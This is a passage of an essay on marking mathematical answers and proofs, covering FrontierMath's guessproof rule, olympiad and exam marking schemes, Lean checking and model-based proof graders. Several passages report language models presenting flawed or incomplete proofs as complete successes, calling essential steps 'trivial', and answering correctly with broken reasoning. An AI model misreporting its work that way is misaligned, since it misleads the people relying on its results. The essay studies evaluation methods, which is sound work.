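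A tester can respond by choosing problems in which the obvious pattern breaks. Suppose some points are marked on a circle and every pair is joined by a straight line, with no three lines crossing at the same place inside. With one, two, three, four and five points, the circle is divided into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 pieces. A solver who keeps doubling will answer 128 for eight points, but the correct number is 99.

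Another protection is to ask the same question several times. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* includes a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) about the smallest number of attempts that guarantees a snail can cross a board with hidden monsters. Trying the 2,023 columns one at a time could take 2,023 attempts, but the answer is 3. Deep Think, a Google model, gave this answer in four tries out of ten, each time with completely incorrect reasoning. It sent the snail down two adjacent columns and then argued that some third attempt must succeed, without saying which. The problem was public before the model's training data ended, so the model may have memorized the answer.

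If a model has a 40% chance of a lucky answer on each try, it has only a 2.6% chance of getting four out of four. A rule that requires only one right answer in ten tries would pass the same model 99% of the time. Testers sometimes use lenient rules. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, cites a FrontierMath score of 20% for OpenAI's o3-mini when it had eight tries at each problem. Over eight independent tries, a 1% chance of a lucky guess grows to nearly 8%.

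Repeating a question doesn't expose a solver who makes the same educated guess every time, so the tester has to change the question. A pupil who reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by cancelling the sixes will get 12/24 wrong with the same method. Similarly, Arcuschin and colleagues could identify the model's lean towards "no" by comparing its answers to the reversed questions about the river and the salt flat, without finding the flaw in either argument. Answer-only scoring with well-chosen pairs of questions can therefore expose bad reasoning that a grader reading one solution at a time might miss.

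### FrontierMath's guessproof rule

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes a benchmark whose problems are all designed to be "guessproof". The answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, and a solver should have less than a 1% chance of guessing one without doing the mathematical work. Reviewers check each problem for shortcuts as well as for correctness.

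The protection a 1% limit gives depends on the score. When the benchmark appeared, no model solved more than 2% of it. If a model had a 1% chance of guessing each problem it couldn't solve, about half of a 2% score could be luck. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on the main set, Tiers 1–3, and 88% on the hardest set, Tier 4. At 87%, guesses with a 1% chance would add only about a tenth of a percentage point. But if the chance were 40%, as with Deep Think and the snail, a model with that score would really have solved about 78% of the problems.

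In its evaluation of Deep Think, Epoch AI describes a correct answer reached without proof. The problem was a variant of one of FrontierMath's public sample problems, and a solver could either recall a formula from a 2020 paper or derive it. When Deep Think tried to derive the formula, it succeeded only by calculating the answer for small cases and guessing the formula from them. Epoch AI says that the actual FrontierMath problems are designed to resist this strategy, but that models can be quite good at it. It also notes that the IMO avoids the risk of correct short answers without the intended reasoning, because judges mark the whole proof.

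The rule may also have been applied unevenly. A mathematician who wrote problems for FrontierMath says in a comment on the LessWrong post that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". The commenter treated the rule as a critical constraint, but says another contributor, Daniel Litt, wrote that he didn't fully internalise it.

The post's author, a former IMO medallist, argues that problems with numerical answers test different skills from proofs. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini had solved 32% of FrontierMath with the help of a programming tool, yet the author knew of no recent IMO problem that the model could solve. The gap didn't last. Models have since improved enormously at both kinds of task, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the proofs of the USA Mathematical Olympiad. A high score on answers may therefore be an early sign of ability with proofs, though in 2025 it would have misled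 anyone who treated the two as the same.

Errors in the answer key have caused more trouble than guessing. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a sample that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. In June 2026 Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of the original 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. Some of the errors had penalised correct work. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that several models had correctly answered a public problem as it was worded, but the wording was a mistake. A script that applies a faulty key makes the same error for every model it grades.

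This weakens the claim that checking answers is reliable, but less than one might expect from the 42%. Scores rose after the update, but the ranking of the models stayed similar, probably because the faulty problems had lowered all the models' scores in much the same way. Errors in an answer key are also easier to fix than errors in judgement. Once someone corrects the key, a computer can re-mark every saved answer, while a new standard for proofs would mean rereading every proof.

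Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that the best models are no longer challenged by text-only tests with easily graded answers and problems that experts can solve in a few hours. Its suggestions include accepting work that is hard to grade, or keeping the easy grading but setting problems that no human has solved.

### Benny and the answer key

A well-known objection to answer-only marking comes from *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics* (1973), in which the education researcher Stanley Erlwanger described a twelve-year-old boy in an American programme called Individually Prescribed Instruction. Pupils worked through the material on their own and moved on when they scored about 80% on a test marked against a key. Benny was making good progress, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils in mathematics.

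Erlwanger asked Benny how he got his answers. To turn a fraction into a decimal, Benny added the top and bottom numbers and put in a decimal point, so 2/10 became 1.2 and 5/10 became 1.5. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 were both 1.5, which didn't trouble him. He also thought 0.3 + 0.4 was 0.07, reasoning that if each number had one digit after the point, the answer should have two. Counting digits this way is correct for multiplication, where 0.7 × 0.5 is 0.35. Benny would therefore have got full marks on a test of multiplying decimals, and his answers would not have shown that he would use the same rule for addition.

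The marking also affected his idea of mathematics. If he wrote 1/2 where the key had 2/4, he expected to be marked wrong, even though he knew the two were equal. He came to see the work as a "wild goose chase" for whatever answer was in the key. A teacher who had asked for his reasons could have found the false rules years earlier.

A defender of answer-only marking can reply that the tests were badly designed. If Benny always put the point before the last digit, his rule would turn a/b into (a + b)/10, which is correct for only four fractions of positive whole numbers: 5/5, 9/6, 32/8 and 81/9. He would have got almost any other conversion question wrong. One addition question would have exposed his rule about decimal places. The 80% pass mark also let a pupil move on with a fifth of the answers wrong, and those might be the ones that showed the false rule.

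The reply is mostly right about Benny, whose rules failed often enough for ordinary questions to reveal them. It is weaker for a rule that fails only in unusual cases, because the tester has to think of those cases in advance. The tester also can't tell from wrong answers which rule produced them, and Erlwanger learned Benny's rules by talking to him. Better questions can't help with proof tasks, because every solution ends in the same line.

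## The case for crediting only a complete argument

In a proof task, the examiner supplies the conclusion and the solver contributes only the argument. People who hold the strict view therefore give full marks to a complete argument and little or nothing to anything else, even if its conclusion is true. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quotes Carl Friedrich Gauss as saying that lawyers count two half proofs as a whole one, but for a mathematician "half proof = 0".

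One bad step matters because mathematicians use theorems as premises for further theorems, and a false premise can support any conclusion. Someone who accepts that 0 = 1 can multiply both sides by any number and conclude that every number is zero. Errors also spread from one paper to another, as when Agélas relied on Vassilev-Missana's false equation.

A bad proof of a true theorem can do harm, even though anyone who relies on the theorem is relying on something true. When Kempe published his flawed proof of the four-color theorem in 1879, nobody could tell that the theorem was true. Readers also reuse the steps of a proof, and a flawed step may be false even when the theorem is true.

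### Being right by luck

A belief can be true without being knowledge. Bertrand Russell's example is someone who looks at a stopped clock just when it shows the right time. They have a true belief about the time and a decent reason for it, but they don't know the time. Since Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, most philosophers have accepted that a true belief held for good reasons can fall short of knowledge if it is true only by luck. A pupil who gets 1/4 by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is in a similar position, with a worse reason, so if marks are for knowing the answer, the pupil hasn't earned them.

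This standard seems hard on mathematicians, who make mistakes even when they are careful. In *Groundwork for a Fallibilist Account of Mathematics* (2021), the philosopher Silvia De Toffoli argues that a "simil-proof" can justify belief in a theorem even if it contains an error, as long as nobody has found the error yet. A simil-proof is an argument that people have checked and accepted as a proof, that others can follow and check for themselves, and that broadly meets the standards of its mathematical community. Her reason is that the main purpose of mathematical justification is to let the community correct its mistakes. She thinks the usual view, that only a genuine proof can justify belief in a theorem, is too strict. It implies that Kempe had no justification for believing his theorem, and neither did any reader who checked his argument before Heawood found the error.

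An examiner can judge a solver's conduct separately from the result. Kempe was entitled to believe the four-colour theorem but had not proved it, so an examiner who credits only complete proofs would withhold full marks but could still think well of him. Because examiners also make mistakes, full marks can only mean that checking has found no error in the argument so far, and the examiner should be able to withdraw them.

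The account also gives a reason to refuse credit for arguments that nobody can check. In the Putnam problem, Claude 3.7 Sonnet appealed to "careful examination" without giving any reasoning the reader could check. A polished proof that a language model has just written isn't yet a simil-proof, because no one has checked it. Its resemblance to a proof is weak evidence that it is correct, since models learn to write in that style whether or not the mathematics works.

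### How olympiads mark

Mathematics contests have applied a version of the strict view for decades. Under the IMO's *General Regulations*, each contestant receives a whole-number score out of seven on each problem. Before the contest, a jury of the national team leaders and a chair approves a marking scheme for each problem. Leaders and the host's coordinators then mark the scripts independently and meet to agree on a score.

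The regulations don't define the individual scores. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who was an IMO coordinator in 2020, describes the traditional meanings in the unofficial *Contest Rules FAQs*:

| Score | Typical work |
|---|---|
| 7 | The problem is solved |
| 6 | A tiny slip that the contestant could repair |
| 5 | A small gap or mistake away from the main idea |
| 2 | A lot of genuine progress |
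| 1 | Some significant progress |
| 0 | Special cases, or pages of routine work |

Scores of 3 and 4 are rare. Graders first decide whether the contestant has essentially solved the problem, and then add or subtract a little. A contestant's total is therefore close to seven times the number of problems solved.

The credit for a correct answer alone depends on each problem's marking scheme, and the IMO's schemes are not generally public. Chen's *Guidance for problem captains* (2025) includes sample schemes from the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), whose American standards Chen describes as harsher than the IMO's. For a problem that asks for all functions with a certain property, the correct answer alone earns 0 points out of 7, while an otherwise complete solution with an incorrect answer earns 6. Other contests may give a little credit for the answer. A marking scheme for the 2022 Nordic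 contest, on the site of Denmark's Georg Mohr competition, gives it 1 point out of 7.

UKMT's *BMO Marking*, a guide to the British Mathematical Olympiad, gives the example of a question that prints the 39 digits of 34! with four of them replaced by a, b, c and d, and asks for the missing digits. A candidate who writes only the correct answer, 2, 0, 0, 3, gets no marks out of 10. The marks are for the reasoning. Withholding them from a bare answer can't be just a precaution against guessing, because four digits allow 10,000 combinations.

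The same guide includes a hypothetical candidate who adds up the long string of digits incorrectly and concludes that c + d − 5 is a multiple of 9, when it should be c + d − 3. The rest of her work is sound, including her other condition, that c − d − 8 is a multiple of 11. The two conditions give her c = 1 and d = 4, which is wrong. Under the guide, a single arithmetic slip loses no marks, so she gets 10 out of 10.

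The Putnam has twelve problems worth 10 points each. Graders mostly give 8, 9 or 10 to solutions that are essentially complete and 0, 1 or 2 to the rest. MAA's *Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025) requires that contestants be told before they start to present all the work that justifies a solution and all the necessary steps of a proof. More than four thousand students enter each year, and according to MIT's *Putnam Competition* the median score is typically zero. Many of them must have had some correct ideas, but the scale gives almost no credit for ideas that fall short of a solution.

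### Models at the olympiad

Early in 2025, leading models did about as well as top human contestants in competitions that require only numerical answers. *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they could also write proofs. The team began giving models the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) within hours of their release, and eventually tested eleven models, with four attempts at each problem. Four experienced olympiad competitors marked the solutions out of seven, and two of them read each solution.

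The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, averaging 12.6 out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. The other seven models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. Three of the top four models came out after the problems were public, so even these scores may be too high.

The judges also classified the first serious error in each failed solution as faulty logic or an unjustified leap, an unproved or false assumption, a hopeless strategy, or a mistake in algebra or arithmetic. Faulty logic was the most common. o3-mini often skipped essential steps by labeling them "trivial". Human contestants usually know when they haven't solved a problem, but the models presented every attempt as a success except two, in which o3 wrote that it had no rigorous solution.

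Problem 5 shows that a correct answer can deserve little credit. It asks for every positive whole number k such that, for all n, the number n + 1 divides the sum of the kth powers of the binomial coefficients in row n of Pascal's triangle. For n = 2 the sum is 2ᵏ + 2, which is a multiple of 3 only when k is even. This rules out every odd k, and a few trials suggest that every even k works. That is the correct answer, but proving it is the hard part, and no model averaged more than 0.3 points. In one attempt, the model QwQ found that all even numbers work and then gave its final answer as 2. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, which seems to have led the model to give one even here.

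These results are now out of date. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO, or about 41 points out of 42. According to *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026), the best of that year's 340 human competitors scored 35, and the median was 6. *Beyond Benchmarks* also reports that a DeepSeek system scored 86% on the 2025 Putnam, marked by the official jury, which would have put it among the top three humans. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) reports that in July 2026, systems from Huawei and Xiaohongshu became the first AI systems to get perfect scores from the IMO's own graders. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores.

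The *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) used an even stricter scale and found similar results. It gave solutions to the IMO 2026 problems only two possible scores, 7 for a complete argument and 0 if any step that the proof depends on was left unproved. Claude Fable 5 completed all six problems on that scale, but none of the weaker models solved problem 3 in any of their eighteen runs.

The few points that olympiads give for partial work can still decide a medal. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA system that official graders gave 30 points at the same IMO, where the gold cutoff was 29. It got full marks on four problems and 1 point on each of the other two. If each problem could have earned only 7 or 0, it would have scored 28 and missed the gold.

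### Ordinary proofs

Olympiad problems are a narrow sample, so Guo and colleagues collected 200 proof problems from exams, textbooks, competitions and the internet: 52 at middle-school level, 88 at high-school level and 60 at undergraduate level. A model grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, passed or failed each proof as a whole and labelled its errors. On 240 proofs, the grader's verdicts had a correlation of 0.88 with the team's own, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

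The best model, a later version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, proved 59.5% of the statements, compared with 32.5% for OpenAI's o3 and 14% for the original DeepSeek-R1. Some failures were on very basic material, such as the triangle inequality (two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third). Gemini's proof relied on the fact that a straight line is the shortest path between two points. The grader failed the proof as circular, because that fact is often itself proved from the triangle inequality.

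A single proof could have several kinds of error. On average across the models, 54% of the failed proofs were incomplete, 44% broke a rule of logic or algebra, 32% were vague in places and 28% used an assumption they had not established. Guo and colleagues note that a proof marked incomplete may be logically sound but rely on an obscure theorem without stating it. So although DeepSeek-R1 scored 14%, some of the other 86% of its proofs may have been logically sound.

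The models are mostly from 2025. The one newer system, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 56.5%, slightly below its predecessors, although it was more capable in general. The lower score may be due to the grader's habits or to the test's rules, which barred coordinate methods in geometry. I would be wary of treating the percentages as a current measure of ability.

### Proofs checked by machine

A human examiner can apply the strict standard only by finding the flaw, but a proof assistant such as Lean applies it mechanically. The idea goes back to David Hilbert's definition of a proof. As *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) explains, a proof in this sense is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier lines, one of the form A and the other of the form "A implies B". Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper written this way.

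Lean makes something close to this standard practical. The solver writes fairly short commands, which Lean expands into a full chain of basic steps. A small core program checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails. A solver can leave a gap by writing "sorry" in place of an argument, but Lean flags every theorem that depends on one.

A proof that reaches the right answer by luck can't earn credit under this system. A solver who wanted to cancel the sixes in 16/64 would first have to prove the general rule, which is false. o3's solution to the functional equation would fail at the step where it considers only straight lines. Instead of citing "standard comparison theorems", as Aletheia's disputed solution did, a solver would have to name a particular theorem, prove it if Lean's library lacked it, and show that its conditions held.

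Models have become good at meeting this standard on contest problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that its system solved all six IMO 2026 problems in Lean, whether it used GPT-5.6 or the open-weight model Kimi K3. It also lists another system as scoring 658 out of 672 on PutnamBench, a collection of formalized Putnam problems. Research mathematics was much harder in May 2026, when *Beyond Benchmarks* found that the best models could prove only 17% of 41 statements from recent papers.

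Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem. For instance, 3 − 5 is 0 in Lean's natural numbers, so a careless translation of a problem about subtraction can change the problem. Contradictory assumptions are worse, because any conclusion can be proved from them.

For problems that ask for an answer, the *IMO Lean formalization conventions* recommend making the solver find the answer, as a human contestant would, instead of giving it in the formal statement. But a solver could then answer the binomial problem with "the set of all k that have the required property". The resulting theorem is true and trivial to prove, so Lean would accept it, and a person would have to notice that the answer only restates the question.

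Some teams separately check that the formal version matches the original. *Magenta* (2026) counts a solution as complete only if it passes Lean and a final judge agrees that the formal proof covers the original problem and the whole informal solution. For the research statements in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a human expert checked each translation. These checks again depend on fallible judgement, though reading a statement is usually much less work than reading its proof.

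### Typing slips and nonsense

An obvious objection to all-or-nothing marking is that it treats very different failures alike. Petrov and colleagues call formal checking "overly punitive" for reasoning that is mostly correct. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) point out in *FormalRewardBench* that a proof failing at its last step gets the same zero as a completely wrong approach.

Human examiners mostly avoid the problem with typing slips. The USEMO doesn't usually deduct points for typos, and the British olympiad forgives one arithmetic error. A reader can correct such a slip without supplying any mathematics, so the argument is essentially complete. Lean can't make this allowance, but a solver who can run the checker before submitting will see the error and fix it. A zero is harsher on a solver who gets most of the way but can't finish, because it doesn't record that progress. Method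 marks, which give credit for correct steps, exist partly to record it.

Defenders of a strict threshold reply that it is harder to exploit. *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), a post on Chen's blog vEnhance, argues that contestants learn from earlier marking schemes. If those schemes award points for small observations, a contestant can collect them by listing special cases without trying to solve the problem. Chen imagines two students who see that coordinates could in principle solve a geometry problem. One realizes that the calculation is too long and stops. The other fills five pages, gets stuck and writes that the result follows by simplifying. Partial credit for the attempt would reward the second student for worse judgement.

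The worry is stronger for language models, which can easily produce five plausible pages. Ulusan and colleagues tested how well models can tell a correct Lean proof from an incorrect one without running Lean. Some of the incorrect proofs had added comments that defended the faulty reasoning. Lean ignores comments, so they don't affect whether it accepts a proof. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, picked the correct proof in both possible orders 59.8% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

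Guo and colleagues defend pass-or-fail marking on similar practical grounds. They accept that a proof's value often lies in one key insight, which deserves a lot of credit despite minor flaws. But a model grader often can't solve the problem itself, so it can't reliably identify the insight. It can more easily check each step.

A strict threshold does make borderline decisions more consequential. After the IMO ended, the NVIDIA system kept working on problem 6 and found a better solution, which a panel of independent mathematicians marked at 4 out of 7. If the only possible marks had been 0 and 7, the panel would have had to give the solution either full credit or none.

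## The case for part credit

Part credit divides the marks for a solution among its steps, so a solver earns some marks for the correct ones. Its defenders think the other two policies discard information, because a solver who makes a mistake on the last line gets the same zero as one who hands in a blank page. Graders who give part credit must also decide how much a correct answer is worth when the method behind it is wrong.

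### Right roots from a false rule

A solver has to find x in the equation

(x + 3)(2 − x) = 4

To solve (x + 3)(2 − x) = 4, the solver writes "x + 3 = 4 or 2 − x = 4" and gets x = 1 or x = −2. Both values are correct, and there are no other solutions. At x = 1 the two factors are 4 and 1, and at x = −2 they are 1 and 4.

The method is still invalid. Pupils solve quadratics using the rule that if two numbers multiply to 0, at least one of them must be 0. No such rule holds for 4, since 2 × 2 is also 4. If the right-hand side were 6, the same method would give x = 3 and x = −4, but the product is −6 at both. The correct solutions would be 0 and −1.

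The example comes from Maxwell (1959), in *Fallacies in Mathematics*, where it opens a chapter of errors that pupils apparently made in earnest, in class or in exams. Maxwell also shows that any quadratic can take a form that rewards this method. If the roots are r and s, the form is

(1 + r − x)(1 − s + x) = 1 + r − s

Multiplying this out and collecting terms gives (x − r)(x − s) = 0, so the roots are r and s. At x = r the first factor is 1, so the second equals the right-hand side. At x = s the second factor is 1, so the first equals the right-hand side. A solver who sets each factor equal to the right-hand side therefore gets s from the first and r from the second. Taking r = 1 and s = −2 gives the equation above.

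The method works only for certain right-hand sides. Suppose the factors are a + x and b − x, and the right-hand side is a nonzero number c. Setting the first factor equal to c gives x = c − a, which makes the second factor a + b − c. The product is c only if that second factor is 1, so c must be a + b − 1. Setting the second factor equal to c leads to the same condition. With a = 3 and b = 2, the only nonzero right-hand side that works is 4. Changing the signs can also make the method fail. The equation (x + 3)(x − 2) = −4 has the same roots, but the method now gives −7 and −2 instead of 1 and −2.

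Maxwell separates three kinds of error. A mistake is a slip of little interest, such as misreading an earlier line. A howler is an error that leads innocently to a correct result. A fallacy leads "by guile" to a wrong but plausible conclusion, a narrower meaning than logicians give the word. In one of Maxwell's howlers, a boy works out a grocery bill by adding up the five prices and ignoring the quantities, which happens to give the correct total.

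Some blatant errors can lead to the correct answer even on a test with a huge range of possible answers. A pupil had to find the largest angle of a triangle with sides 4, 7 and 9, and wrote that its sine was 9/7, or 1.2857, although no angle has a sine above 1. The pupil then split 1.2857 into 1, the sine of 90°, and 0.2857, the sine of 16°36′, and added the two angles to get 106°36′, which is correct to the nearest minute. Nobody would guess such an angle, so a grader who saw only the answer would have good reason to assume a sound method.

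### What examiners pay for

School examiners have standard kinds of mark for partly correct work. In English A-level mark schemes, a method mark (M) is for trying to apply a correct method, even with an arithmetic slip. An accuracy mark (A) is for a correct result, but the candidate normally has to earn the related method mark first. An independent mark (B) doesn't depend on a method mark. A follow-through mark (ft) is for a result that is wrong only because the candidate correctly used an earlier wrong value. If a mark is labelled "correct solution only" (cso), the examiner gives it only if the work leading to the result contains no error.

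The International Baccalaureate, a school diploma taught in many countries, also uses M and A marks and adds R marks for reasoning. Its follow-through marks are mainly for candidates who carry a wrong answer from one part of a question into the next. In AP Calculus, an American course that can earn university credit, examiners give the nine points on each written question for specific things, such as setting up the right integral. An answer with no supporting work usually earns nothing.

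Suppose the quadratic is worth four marks:

1. a method mark for multiplying out and collecting everything on one side
2. an accuracy mark for x² + x − 2 = 0
3. a method mark for solving the resulting quadratic
4. an accuracy mark for both roots

Three solvers attempt it. The first commits the howler. The second makes one sign error when multiplying out, gets x² − x − 2 = 0, and solves that correctly to find 2 and −1. The third makes the same error, then another when collecting terms, and so gets x² + x − 2 = 0 and the correct roots.

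| Scoring rule | Howler (1 and −2) | One slip (2 and −1) | Two slips that cancel (1 and −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| All or nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Method and accuracy marks | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The same, with follow-through on the roots | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| The same, with accuracy marks for a correct solution only | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The all-or-nothing row shows the marks solvers would get if any error meant zero. The British olympiad's guide allows one arithmetic slip, so the second solver might well get full marks under it.

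The howler earns nothing under any of the exam rules, because the accuracy marks depend on method marks that the solver never earned. This kind of part credit is therefore no more generous to a lucky answer than the strict view is. It most helps the second solver, whose answer is wrong. The howler would score only if the scheme made the last mark independent, and then it would get 1 out of 4. Requiring some supporting work wouldn't prevent this, since the solver did show work, so the examiner has to judge whether the work supports the answer.

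The howler also needed only one short check to earn full marks. If the solver had substituted both values into the equation and added that a quadratic has at most two roots, that would have proved the answer. The false rule would then have served only to find two numbers to try.

Graders can also set part credit by measuring how much of a correct proof the solver supplied. Illinois Wesleyan University's *How Are Proofs Graded?* describes a logic instructor who deletes unnecessary and incorrect steps, completes the proof in as few steps as possible, and gives marks for the proportion that was the student's own. If a necessary step has the wrong justification, the instructor corrects the justification and gives the step at least half credit. If the corrected solution to the quadratic has four steps and the howler contains only the last, with a bad reason, it earns at least an eighth of the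 marks.

Some teachers avoid points altogether. In *Specs grading with the EMRF rubric, part 2*, a professor describes a student who made a serious algebra error at the start of a problem and did everything after it correctly. Under follow-through marking, the student would have earned credit for most of that work. The professor gave it an R, for "needs revision", and the student argued for an M, for "meets expectations". The R was not final, because students could redo assessments. Part credit matters less when a solver can try again, as a language model usually can.

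### Judges who disagree

The exam schemes work best on routine questions, where the examiner can list the likely steps in advance. Grading a proof takes more judgement, and markers can differ widely on the same proof.

Moore (2016), in *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs*, asked four professors to mark six undergraduate proofs of elementary theorems out of 10. In a second interview, they saw one another's marks and comments on three proofs, marked those again, and marked a seventh. Scores differed by at least 3 points on five of the seven proofs. The professors agreed that logical correctness, clarity, fluency and evidence of understanding mattered most, and gave little weight to notation, layout and grammar. They still had to judge how serious each error was and what thinking had led the student to it.

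Four professors are too few to show how large the spread usually is. A pass-or-fail mark would not remove the problem, because a strict threshold makes borderline disagreements matter more.

*How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018) tested whether a proof's mark depends on who the marker thinks wrote it. Nine research mathematicians at one American university each read three slightly shortened proofs, which the interviewer said came from a colleague's lecture. The interviewer then presented the same proofs as a student's work and asked for a mark out of 10 for each, and a mark for a fuller version.

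One proof showed that some run of 100 consecutive whole numbers contains no primes. It used the numbers from 101! + 2 to 101! + 101, where 101! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to 101. Since 2 divides 101! + 2, 3 divides 101! + 3, and so on up to 101, none of them is prime. The shortened proofs left out small details, such as what a new variable stood for, and every mathematician could follow them.

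*The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof* (Davies, Miller and Infante, 2021) reanalysed the interviews. Most of the mathematicians accepted a proof when they thought a colleague had written it, but were more critical of the same text from a student. One admitted to assuming that a colleague's proof was correct when reading it. Another would accept the shortened proof about primes from a student of real analysis, a more advanced course, but was less convinced by it from a beginner. Three would grade more leniently in an exam than on homework because exam candidates are short of time.

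Several mathematicians also gave credit for what they thought the student understood. In one shortened proof, the writer went straight from "n² is even" to "n is even". This did not bother one mathematician, who thought a student "wouldn't say it without understanding it". In an advanced course, another was happy with serious gaps if the student had the right concept and was heading in the right direction.

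Researchers have not settled how much mathematicians disagree about proofs in general. Davies and colleagues cite one study in which mathematicians mostly agreed about which arguments were proofs and differed only over unusual cases, such as proofs by diagram or computer. But *Diversity in Proof Appraisal*, by Inglis and Aberdein, found widespread disagreement about the qualities of a single proof, including its precision. People may agree that a proof works and still disagree about how precise it is, and with part credit that disagreement can affect the mark.

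### Charity towards a model

A marker who fills a gap in a student's proof is using the written text as evidence of what the student knows. This is reasonable if students who can write the surrounding steps nearly always know the missing one. The inference is weaker for language models, which can imitate the style of a proof without having the argument. For example, o3-mini called essential steps "trivial", but this was not evidence that it could prove them.

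Whether a marker should excuse a gap in a proof depends more on what is missing than on who wrote it. A marker loses little by excusing a step that any competent reader could fill in a line, and it would be silly to doubt that a model which can solve olympiad problems can get from "n² is even" to "n is even". But if the gap is where the difficulty of the problem lies, as with o3's unproved claim that 5x was the only solution to its functional equation, the marker would be giving credit for work that the problem asked for and the model didn't show.

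The usual reasons for leniency with students don't apply well to models either. A marker forgives a gap in an exam script because the candidate was under pressure and can no longer be asked to fill it. A model is usually still available, so the grader can ask it to fill the gap and mark the reply. For someone who wants to rely on the result, this is better than leniency, because the reply either supplies the missing argument or shows that the model can't. For someone measuring what the model can do unaided, the extra question is a hint, and the grader should record that the first attempt was incomplete.

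### Marking model proofs out of seven

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested part credit on proofs by language models. Its dataset, ProofBench, has 145 problems from six contests held between 2022 and 2025, including the IMO, the USAMO and the Putnam. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a solution to every problem. Five experts with olympiad or Putnam experience marked the 435 solutions on the olympiad scale of 0 to 7.

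Each problem had its own marking scheme, which Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote from a reference solution. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality, and could depart from a scheme when a solution used a different valid approach.

One scheme is for a USAMO problem from 2025 about a polynomial P of degree n, with no repeated roots and a non-zero constant term. For some k smaller than n, every polynomial of degree at most k that divides P, written out up to the xᵏ term, has at least one coefficient equal to zero. The task is to prove that P has a root that is not a real number. The reference solution assumes that all the roots are real and looks for a contradiction. The scheme divides it into four parts:

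- 1 mark for reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1.
- 2 marks for removing one root at a time. This gives n polynomials, each with a zero among its n − 2 inner coefficients, so two of them must have a zero in the same position.
- 2 marks for showing that if both of those roots are removed, the polynomial that remains has two zero coefficients in a row.
- 2 marks for proving that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct.

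Under the scheme, a solution that stops after the second part can get at most 3 points, and one with a flawed proof of the last part can get at most 5. Merely stating theorems or trying specific examples earns nothing.

For the 41% of solutions that at least two of the experts marked, the scores were within 1 point of each other 87.5% of the time. Most solutions were poor, with a mean score of 2.38 and a median of 1, according to a poster about the work by Ma and colleagues. The models are from 2025, so these scores are weak evidence about current models, but the solutions are still useful for testing graders.

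Of the automatic graders the team then tried, ProofGrader came closest to the experts. It gives o3 both the reference solution and the marking scheme, and combines five separate runs. With the median of the five as its score, it differed from the experts by 0.926 points on average and was within 1 point of them 77.7% of the time. A grader that gave every solution in ProofBench 1 out of 7 would be off by at least 1.38 points on average. ProofGrader was somewhat less consistent with the experts than they were with one another.

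The marking scheme made a large difference. With no reference solution or marking scheme, a single run of o3 was off by an average of 1.68 points and overmarked by an average of 0.92. With both, the average error fell to 0.96 and the tendency to overmark disappeared. But accuracy fell when the grader used a different scheme from the experts. So ProofGrader's accuracy partly reflects agreement with one particular division of the marks, and another reasonable examiner might have divided them differently.

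### What a pass-or-fail mark throws away

A pass-or-fail mark doesn't show which of two failed proofs is better. The poster includes a solution to a 2025 IMO problem that an expert marked 6 out of 7. The solution had most of the argument and a minor arithmetic slip. A pass-or-fail grader found an incorrect inequality and a false side claim, and rejected the proof.

To measure the loss, Ma and colleagues had o3 write 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and experts marked all 464. Each automatic grader then picked the proof it considered best for each problem. ProofGrader's picks had an average expert score of 4.14. Those of a simple pass-or-fail grader averaged 2.48, and perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. ProofGrader therefore closed 78% of the gap:

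(4.14 − 2.48) / (4.62 − 2.48) ≈ 0.78

This is good evidence that finer marks help, but the 78% overstates how much. The pass-or-fail graders had at most a reference solution, while ProofGrader also had the marking scheme and combined five runs. Those advantages must account for some of the improvement, since graders that used the 0-to-7 scale without a scheme also did noticeably worse than ProofGrader.

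The test is also partly circular, because it scores each choice by the chosen proof's mark out of 7, so picking a 4 instead of a 1 counts as a gain of 3. Someone who needs a complete proof gains nothing from that choice, because neither proof is complete. A defender of strict marking would count how often each grader picked a proof worth 7. But the difference may well matter to someone who plans to have a model improve the chosen proof, because the better attempt could be a better place to start.

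### Points for fluent nonsense

The first grading schemes that models wrote for ProofBench allowed the kind of point-collecting that Chen warns about. Expert reviewers said that many of the schemes gave marks for merely stating a lemma or formula, without proving it or indicating why it mattered. They considered this the most important fault to fix.

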